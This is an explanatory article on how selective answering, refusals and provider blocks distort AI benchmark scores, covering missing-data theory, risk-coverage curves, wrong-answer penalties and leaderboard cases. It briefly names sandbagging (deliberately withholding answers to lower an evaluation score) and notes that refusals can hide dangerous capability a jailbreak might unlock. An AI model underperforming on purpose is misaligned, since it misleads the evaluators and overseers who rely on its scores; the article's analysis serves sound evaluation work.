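# How selective answering can hide capability and risk in AI model evaluations

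## What is selective answering, and why are the missing answers informative?

Selective answering happens when an AI model under test leaves some questions blank and the blanks follow a pattern. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks to measure language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct results, and the usual score is the percentage correct. Developers use these scores to compare models, customers to choose between them, and safety researchers to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Because the score is a percentage, all of them have to decide whether blanks count toward the total.

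The way an evaluator scores refusals can greatly change a model's result. In June 2026, the testing company Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so the company used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer the questions Fable 5 declined. With those substitute answers, the score was 93.18%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

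### Kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is any test question for which the evaluator has no scorable answer, for any reason. Coverage is the share of questions that did get a scorable answer. In an abstention, the model says that it does not know or is not sure enough. In a refusal, it declines for policy or safety reasons, as it might when asked about growing a virus. In a provider block, a filter run by the company stops the request before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the evaluator. Non-answers can also be accidental, as when a request times out or the grading program cannot parse the reply. A model could in principle also withhold answers to lower its score, which would be a form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

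Fable 5's answers were missing largely because Anthropic, its provider, had blocked the requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), small separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests in sensitive fields, and flagged requests go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal instead, unless they had turned this fallback on. In Anthropic's own coding tool, the switch happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains. An evaluator who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Those questions also count as unanswered when measuring Fable 5 itself.

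Coverage also depends on the software around the model. In September 2026 the biology software company LatchBio ran the successor, Fable 5.1, through its benchmarks with two harnesses (the programs that give a model its tasks and carry out its commands). On one benchmark the model refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in the other. Most refusals on the biosecurity tasks came almost instantly, which suggests a filter on the incoming request. On other tasks, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after four commands.

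Non-answers are harder to sort by cause than the definitions suggest. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, uses "abstention" for all of them, whether the cause is the question, the model's knowledge or a conflict with human values. It also allows for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Counting rules therefore differ. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares a grader's judgement with a stricter rule that accepts only declared abstentions. For one model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but only 1% met the stricter rule. Some evaluators do record different kinds of non-answer separately. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested models as judges of other texts and recorded declines flagged by the provider separately from garbled output. One Claude model declined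 about 25% of the items on the relevance of medical passages and none in the other three tasks. Most of the other models declined nothing.

### Three accuracies from one test

Suppose two models sit the same test of 1,000 questions.

| | Answered | Right | Coverage | Answered-only accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 320 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Model B | 950 | 570 | 95% | 60% | 57% |

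Answered-only accuracy, which the technical literature calls selective accuracy, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered. Overall accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, so a non-answer counts as wrong. Model A leads by 20 points on answered-only accuracy but trails by 25 on overall accuracy, and a developer could truthfully advertise either result.

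Benchmarks use both conventions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores every non-answer as incorrect, so that all models share one denominator and none can raise its score by abstaining on hard items. *GYROval* (2026), which tests cultural values by having models choose between two options, leaves refusals out of the analysis because neither option is correct. As a check, it repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common response to that item.

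A third quantity is full-answer accuracy: the accuracy the model would have had if it had answered every question. It is a counterfactual, and it obeys a simple identity:

full-answer accuracy = coverage × answered-only accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on the skipped questions

For Model A this comes to 0.32 + 0.60 × *m*, where *m* is the share of the 600 skipped questions that it would have got right. The test data give every number except *m*. Answered-only accuracy in effect assumes that *m* is 80%, the same as on the answered questions, and overall accuracy assumes that it is zero, but neither value comes from the data.

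### Rubin's three classes of missing data

Statisticians have long dealt with survey respondents who skip questions and patients who drop out of trials. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) examines when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data go missing and still draw correct conclusions. The answer depends on how that process relates to the missing values. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* (van Buuren) describes the three classes of missing data that came from this work, each of which can be illustrated with an exam.

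Data are **missing completely at random** when every value has the same chance of going missing. For example, a school might give each pupil one of several test forms, chosen by lot. The pupil's answers to the other forms are then missing for reasons unrelated to what the pupil knows. An AI model's answers would be missing in the same way if a server dropped requests at random. In such cases, answered-only accuracy is a fair but less precise estimate of full-answer accuracy.

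Data are, confusingly, called **missing at random** when the chance of a gap varies, but only with things the analyst has recorded. Computer-adaptive tests work this way, since the program picks each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, call this internal selection. Strong pupils see few easy questions, so the raw percentage of correct answers is misleading, but an analyst can correct for this because the earlier answers that determined each gap are recorded. An AI test meets the same condition if, among questions that are alike in everything recorded, whether the model answers is unrelated to whether its answer would be right. For example, the condition would hold if a model refused chemistry questions at random half the time and the evaluator had recorded each question's topic.

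Data are **missing not at random** when whether a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, a pupil may leave a question blank because she does not know the answer. Of two pupils with identical records, the one who would have got the question wrong is more likely to skip it.

Whether a model's missing answers are "missing at random" depends on what the evaluator recorded as well as on the model. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) estimates the accuracy a model would have if it answered every question, and it assumes that the whole input is recorded. Under that assumption, abstentions are missing at random whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because the model has never seen the answer key and so its decision to abstain cannot depend on it. If the evaluator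 kept only a topic label, the same abstentions may be missing not at random, because the model may skip the harder questions within a topic such as chemistry. The term has been used inconsistently, as *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out, so it helps to check which version an author has in mind.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, classify safety refusals in two different ways. In one simulation, refusals are listed with rate limits and slow connections as a cause of answers missing completely at random. In another, questions that trigger safety mechanisms are an example of data missing not at random. The first classification is hard to reconcile with LatchBio's finding that Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on pathogens and never refused tasks on model organisms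 such as zebrafish and mice. The second simulation picks questions at random and deletes only the wrong answers to them. This is a good imitation of a model that abstains when it would fail, but a poorer one of safety refusals, because a filter that blocks virology questions removes right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Which way the error runs

The identity above shows that answered-only accuracy is higher than full-answer accuracy if the model would have done worse on the skipped questions than on the ones it answered, and lower if it would have done better. Overall accuracy cannot exceed full-answer accuracy, because it gives no credit for blanks. The gap depends on how many of the blanks the model could have filled correctly.

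Suppose first that all 600 of Model A's blanks are abstentions on questions where it was unsure, and that it would have got 30% of them right if forced to answer. That adds 180 correct answers to the 320, for a full-answer accuracy of 50%, so the advertised 80% overstates its ability by 30 points. Now suppose that the blanks are all refusals in subjects it handles well, and that it would have got 90% of them right. That adds 540 correct answers, for a full-answer accuracy of 86%. In this case the 80% is slightly low, and the 32% is too low by 54 points. Model B, with only 50 blanks, would score about 60% in either case. B is therefore more capable than A in the first case and less capable in the second, even though the score sheet is identical in both.

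The second story has real counterparts. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, though it judged that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. On GPQA Diamond, substitute answers from Opus 4.8 raised the score by almost 38 points, so Opus 4.8 must have got a large share of the refused questions right. Fable 5, the stronger model, could probably have answered those questions too. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, falls from 85.02% to 79.03% when tasks completed with help from a fallback model count as failures. There were 23 such tasks out of 267, and the drop implies that about 16 of them had been successes.

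High scores on partly answered tests also need careful interpretation. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave several models a test of practical laboratory methods. Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the questions, but on those it answered, it beat a newer model that had refused none. Opus 4 may have been the better model, or the questions it answered may have been easier. In a more extreme case, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on a benchmark. LatchBio concluded that comparing it numerically with the earlier Opus 5 was very difficult, partly because the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

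Educational testers have long scored blanks by their cause. Lord (1974) argued that omitted items cannot properly count as wrong when the aim is to estimate ability. NCES's *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP* (2008) describes how the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, scores each kind of blank. If a pupil leaves the last questions in a block empty, the scorers generally assume that time ran out and treat those questions as unseen. A blank followed by answered questions counts as a deliberate omission. On a multiple-choice item, it earns the value of a random guess, which is a quarter of a mark if there are four options.

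The omission rule assumes that pupils omit answers only when they could do no better than guess. If Model A's test had four options per question, the rule would count 150 of its 600 blanks as correct, for a score of 47%. That is close to the true 50% in the abstention story but far below the true 86% in the refusal story.

### Three things an evaluator may want to know

The right treatment also depends on the purpose of the test. The table gives scores for the two stories about Model A under three purposes.

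| What the evaluator wants to know | Treatment of a non-answer | If all 600 are abstentions | If all 600 are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness as deployed | The user got no answer | 32% | 32% |
| Underlying capability | The result is unknown | 50% | 86% |
| Risk if safeguards fail | Refusals turn into answers; abstentions stay blank | 32% | 86% |

*Usefulness as deployed* is how useful the product is to a customer. A biologist whose request is blocked gets no answer, however much the model knows, so overall accuracy is a sensible measure. It counts an abstention as a wrong answer, which is a little harsh because "I don't know" usually does less damage than a confident mistake. If the product passes blocked requests to a second model, that model's answers should count too. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, scored Fable 5 this way and found that the fallback was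 used in about 8% of the tasks in its index. This score measures the service, which can change while the model stays the same. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic retuned its classifiers and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

*Underlying capability* is full-answer accuracy, which researchers need to track progress or compare models. When a model leaves a question blank, the evaluator has to estimate the missing result, put limits on it or find a way to collect it, rather than count the blank as a failure or drop the question from the test.

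*Risk if safeguards fail* concerns someone who gets past the refusals and filters, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. The cause of each blank matters most here, because a model that refused a question may answer it correctly once the safeguards are gone, while a model that abstained because it didn't know the answer mostly still can't. Counting refusals as failures therefore makes the model look incapable in the areas its developer was worried enough to block. This is why evaluators sometimes test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, according to Artificial Analysis, but has additional guardrails. It refused nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. Scoring those refusals as failures, for example, would put Fable 5 near zero in biology, even though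 Anthropic's own assessments found that it could give a malicious actor significant help in that field.

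## How can a model score better by answering fewer questions?

Counting refusals as failures can make a strong model look weak. But on several common metrics, a model can also raise its score by skipping the questions it would probably get wrong, even with no gain in knowledge.

Take Model B from the earlier example, which answered 950 of 1,000 questions and got 570 right. Suppose that it gives a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer, and that its developer can set a threshold below which it replies "I don't know" instead. Raising the threshold might have these effects:

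| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Answered-only accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 570 | 380 | 60% | 57% |
| 30% | 800 | 540 | 260 | 67.5% | 54% |
| 50% | 600 | 460 | 140 | 76.7% | 46% |
| 70% | 400 | 350 | 50 | 87.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 19% |

The developer could advertise any of the figures from 60% to 95%, even though the model's knowledge never changed. Each step removes the answers the model was least sure of, which were right less often than the rest. Only 30 of the first 150 answers removed were right. Overall accuracy still falls at every step, and by the last row the model has given up 380 right answers to avoid 370 wrong ones.

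Answering fewer questions raises a model's answered-only accuracy only if the model is right more often when it is more confident. If Model B were right 60% of the time at every level of confidence, its answered-only accuracy would stay at 60% wherever the developer set the threshold. A rise therefore shows that the model can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, which is a useful skill but a different one from knowing the answers.

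Training that discourages guessing can have the same effect as an explicit numerical threshold, and so can test instructions that tell the model to answer only when it is sure.

### Risk–coverage curves

One remedy is to plot risk against coverage for every threshold. Risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong, or one minus answered-only accuracy. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied this trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list, recording the risk after each one. Model B's risk is 5% at 20% coverage, 12.5% at 40% and 40% at 95%.

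Changing the threshold moves the model to another point on the same curve, so the developer gains nothing from it. The curve drops only if the model gets more answers right or better separates right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average of the risks recorded on the way down the list. A lower area is better. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two right. If it was most confident about the two right answers, the risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and the area is about 0.21. If it was most confident about the two wrong ones, the risks are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the area is about 0.79, even though accuracy is 50% in both cases.

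The area depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones, so a model can do well by being strong enough in either. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, separates the two by subtracting the smallest area possible at the model's accuracy. The remainder is the area added by bad sorting, which is zero for the first model above.

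Curves need data that many evaluations don't collect, including a confidence score for every answer. Some tests do require one, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. Its official prompt calls for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With those scores, an evaluator can apply any confidence threshold after the test has been run.

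The other requirement is harder to meet because a full curve runs to 100% coverage, which means the evaluator has to see the answers the model would normally withhold. A developer may have them, but an outside tester usually sees only "I don't know". Model B's curve stops at 95% coverage and Model A's at 40%, and the area under a curve that stops early omits the part where most of the errors would be.

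### Comparing models at the same coverage

An evaluator who has only part of each curve can still compare two models at a level of coverage that both reach. Model A answered 400 questions and got 80% of them right. Model B's 400 most confident answers were 87.5% right, so B is more accurate at matched coverage, although A leads by 20 points when each model sets its own threshold. The evaluator can also fix the accuracy and compare how many questions each model answers. B could answer about 520 questions before its accuracy fell to 80%, while A answered 400. Researchers have used matched coverage to compare how models classify names.

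An evaluator can match the two models' coverage by discarding B's less confident answers until it reaches 40%, but cannot raise A to 95% without the answers A never gave. Even at 40% coverage, the models may have answered different questions, because each is scored on the 400 that were easiest for it. That is a fair test of how well a model selects questions, but a weak test of its knowledge.

Refusals cause a more serious problem, because matched coverage relies on a model skipping the questions it is least sure about. If Model A's unanswered questions are refusals in its best subjects, matched coverage still ranks Model B higher, even though A is more capable. Matched coverage corrects for a cautious threshold, but not for a policy or filter that removes questions the model could have answered.

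### An early precedent

Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers had found that a benchmark could reward models for not answering. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They counted a reply as truthful if it avoided saying anything false, so a model could have earned a perfect truthfulness score by answering every question with "I have no comment."

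They therefore also recorded whether each reply was informative. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so well over half of its truthful replies were uninformative. The human baseline was 94% truthful and 87% both truthful and informative. These models are long out of date, but the gap shows how much of a high truthfulness score can come from non-committal answers.

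### AA-Omniscience

A more recent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), makes abstention part of the score. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. For one question, the model has to give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no web search or other tools. Their instructions are to be clear if they don't know an answer, because that is better than getting it wrong. A second AI model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

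The benchmark has three main metrics:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Accuracy is the same as overall accuracy. The hallucination rate divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct, and should show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and a blank counts as zero. Here are the results for Models A and B, for B with two of the thresholds above, and for a model that never answers:

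| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 32% | 11.8% | 24 |
| Model B | 57% | 88.4% | 19 |
| Model B, 50% threshold | 46% | 25.9% | 32 |
| Model B, 90% threshold | 19% | 1.2% | 18 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Model A gave 80 wrong answers and left 600 blanks, so its hallucination rate is 80 ÷ 680, or about 12%. Model B gave 380 wrong answers and left 50 blanks, so its rate is 380 ÷ 430, or about 88%. B answered 250 more questions correctly but scores worse on both new metrics.

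The net score limits how much a model can gain by leaving questions blank. Withholding a wrong answer raises the score by as much as withholding a right one lowers it, so leaving a question blank helps on average only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. A different penalty for wrong answers would change that cutoff. Model B's score therefore peaks at the 50% threshold and falls at higher ones.

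The hallucination rate has no such limit. Withholding a wrong answer lowers the numerator, and withholding a right one raises the denominator, because the formula counts every blank as a question the model couldn't answer. Any blank therefore improves the rate unless it is already zero, and a model that leaves every question blank gets the best possible result.

A model that declines a question on policy grounds is graded "not attempted" and gets the same credit as one that admits it doesn't know the answer. The grade also covers some hedged guesses. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model says it doesn't know who came up with a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the response is graded "not attempted". A model could therefore give users its guesses without risking the penalty for a wrong answer,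 as long as it first said that it didn't know.

At launch, the benchmark was hard enough that declining to answer could make a large difference to a model's score. Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of just 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. By the formulas above, its net score was about −6, higher than GPT-5's score of about −10, even though GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right.

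Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth, because only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero. They add that no model came close to doing this. The two lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

### A one-billion-parameter model at the top

Less than a year later, a model did come close. In May 2026, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, which has one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is very few by current standards. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model declined the vast majority of the questions. Its net score of −1 was the highest in its size class. Models of similar size attempted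 many more questions and scored between −70 and −89.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Based on that 1% rate and its net score of −1, MiniCPM5-1B got at most about 1% of the questions right. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% right.

At least one reader took the result at face value. On the *MiniCPM5-1B* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user asked why such a small model was beating the leading ones and whether it was almost the ideal tool for retrieving knowledge. Someone, apparently from the model's developer, OpenBMB, replied that a small model can get a high non-hallucination rate by often refusing or saying that it doesn't know. They called this a limitation of the evaluation and recommended reading the rate together with the answer rate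 and accuracy. For that reason, the developers had not advertised the result.

MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same family, shows the same effect on the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of the full set right and scored −12. Qwen3.5 9B, which has more than three times as many parameters, got 16% right and scored −53, which means it was wrong on 69%. MiniCPM5-2B therefore scored 41 points higher with half as many correct answers.

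A natural next check would be to compare the two models at the same coverage. MiniCPM5-2B was right on about 28% of the questions it attempted. If Qwen3.5 9B had answered only the 29% of questions it was most confident about, its accuracy could have been as high as 55% if that group included all its right answers, or well below 28% if its confidence was a poor guide. Calculating the actual figure would require a confidence score for each answer, which the published scores don't include.

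Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, and it warns that scores are not directly comparable with the first version. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
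|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower effort setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The leading models now have net scores well above zero, so a model that answered nothing would no longer rank near the top. Caution still affects the order among them. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, which means it got 22% wrong. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it leads Fable 5.1 by eight points despite having fewer correct answers. Fable 5.1's results also include replies from its fallback model.

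The hallucination rate also counts towards a more prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index combines nine evaluations, and gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Model A would earn 7.6 of these 15 points and Model B 6.3. A model that never answered would earn 5. Five points out of 100 could change the order of two models with similar scores, though they will not make a weak model look like a leading one.

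### When silence helps the user

A good argument for these metrics is that a wrong answer is often worse than none. Suppose a user looks up every question the model leaves blank and always finds the right answer. With Model A, the user gets 920 right answers and 80 wrong ones after 600 searches. With Model B, the user does only 50 searches but gets 620 right answers and 380 wrong ones, with no way of telling which are which. For someone checking drug doses or legal deadlines, A is clearly the better assistant, even though it knows less.

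The same reasoning applies when the model does the searching. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems with access to outside tools, because they can send a question to a tool when they can't answer it. On this view, a small model like MiniCPM5-1B doesn't need to store many facts. Artificial Analysis called the model's abstentions the more honest posture.

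However, the value of a blank answer depends on the task. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as writing new software. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Blanks may also be less useful to a user with nowhere else to look, who would get 320 right answers from Model A and 570 from Model B.

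The defence is strongest when the blanks fall on questions the model would have got wrong. If all of Model A's blanks are abstentions, 180 of the 600 searches were for answers it could have given correctly. If they are refusals in its best subjects, 540 of them were. The model that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0%, but the user has to do all 1,000 searches, as they would without a model.

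## Does penalising wrong answers solve the problem?

Most benchmarks give no marks for a blank and deduct none for a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guess still has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the mark, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper shows that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests and so end up with models that guess.

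Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade each reply from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply containing made-up details.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes changing how mainstream benchmarks are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence by comparison. It also proposes stating the penalty in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

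### The break-even rule

The formula comes from a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *p* points. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × *p*

This is more than the zero it would get for a blank only when

*c* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

With a penalty of 1, answering raises a model's expected score when the model is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, the cutoff is 75%: a model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses an average of 0.2. With no penalty, the cutoff is zero, so the model should always guess. Solving the same inequality for *p* gives Kalai and colleagues' formula. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% cutoff, but the formula gives 3. Halving AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 would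 lower its cutoff from 50% to about 33%.

### The penalty decides the ranking

Suppose each wrong answer loses *p* points. Model A gave 320 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so it scores 320 − 80*p*. Model B gave 570 right and 380 wrong, so it scores 570 − 380*p*. The scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.83 (300*p* = 250), above which A scores higher.

| Penalty | Answering pays above | Model A | Model B | Model B at its best threshold |
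|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 320 | 570 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 280 | 380 | 410 |
| 1 | 50% | 240 | 190 | 320 |
| 3 | 75% | 80 | −570 | 200 |
| 9 | 90% | −400 | −2,850 | 100 |

The ranking of some real models is even more sensitive to the choice of penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two points. Any penalty above about 0.04 reverses the order. At a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a model that answered nothing would rank above them.

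There is no correct penalty to settle such cases. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Partly for this reason, they argue for stating the penalty openly. A model that is told the penalty can adjust its level of caution, instead of using a single level that suits some penalties and not others.

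The last column of the table gives Model B's score at each penalty with the best of the five confidence thresholds from the earlier example. B then scores higher than A at every penalty shown. The 70% threshold alone would be enough, because it gives B more right answers and fewer wrong ones than A. A's lead at high penalties therefore came from B's poorly chosen threshold, not from a difference in knowledge.

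### Negative marking in human exams

Exam boards have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics tests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The classic correction for guessing deducts 1/(*k* − 1) marks for a wrong answer to a question with *k* options, so a blind guess scores zero on average. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a mark and the break-even confidence is 20%. The NAEP rule for omitted questions makes the same correction by raising the score for a blank instead of lowering the score for a wrong answer.

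The correction cancels the advantage of blind guessing, but not that of informed guessing. Suppose two pupils can each rule out two of the five options on 12 questions and have no idea which of the remaining three is right. Each guess gains an average of 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/4), or a sixth of a mark. A pupil who guesses on all 12 can expect to gain two marks, while one who leaves them blank gains none. Both know the same amount, so the difference in their marks comes from their willingness to take a risk.

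A harsher penalty doesn't fix this. If the penalty for a wrong answer were a full mark, each of those guesses would lose a third of a mark on average, and the bold pupil would finish four marks behind. The score would still depend on the pupil's temperament or understanding of the rules, as well as on knowledge.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Many language models hardly react to a penalty for wrong answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were mostly wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost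 no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models in the comparison improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not used. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for answering nothing, which suggests that they were also overconfident.

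*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found much the same with 11 models then at the frontier. The models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical or science questions, even as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* summarises a partly positive result from a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still didn't abstain enough at thresholds of 75% and 90%, where all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

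A rise in abstention can also have little to do with the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four small open models. Telling the models to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. One model's decisions were inconsistent on up to 40% of the questions, for instance when it declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one.

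To check whether the models simply didn't know how confident to be, the same study showed them a candidate answer with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on the study's measure of responsiveness, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They have three to eight billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading models, so the result may not apply to those. But it does show that an evaluator can't take a high abstention rate as proof that a model is weighing the penalty.

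### Rewarding "I don't know"

An evaluator can offer points for abstaining instead of raising the penalty for mistakes. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions with known answers, many of them about obscure subjects. The model either gave an answer with a confidence score or said "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it had to give its best guess, so the researchers could see whether the withheld answers would have been right.

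They compared three prompts. The first offered 1 point for a right answer and took 1 off for a wrong one. The second added 0.4 points for "I don't know". The third kept those payoffs and added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, with overall accuracy and the first forced-answer figure calculated from the published rates:

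| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | Overall accuracy | Wrong, if best guesses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs for right and wrong answers | 85% | 48.6% | 44% | 55% |
| With 0.4 points for "I don't know" | 69% | 41.8% | 40% | 55.5% |
| With the five principles as well | 56% | 35.5% | 36% | 55.0% |

Answered-only accuracy rose from 51.4% with the first prompt to 64.5% with the third, while full-answer accuracy stayed at about 45%. The model was no more capable than before, but it had become better at withholding wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it gave about 21 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, so most of the new blanks replaced errors.

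Offering a reward for abstaining mattered much more than the size of the reward. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of *r* for abstaining, answering gives the higher expected score when confidence exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, so raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the cutoff from 60% to 90%. Yet this increase lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage only from 69% to 65% without the five principles, and coverage rose slightly with them. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points had no visible benefit either. At that penalty, 42.5% of the answers given were wrong, compared with 41.8% at a penalty of 1.

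The effect also varied between models. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reward alone did not reduce errors on PopQA, and the improvement came from the principles. On SimpleQA Verified, a much harder benchmark, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 89% of the questions it answered under the first prompt and 87% under the third.

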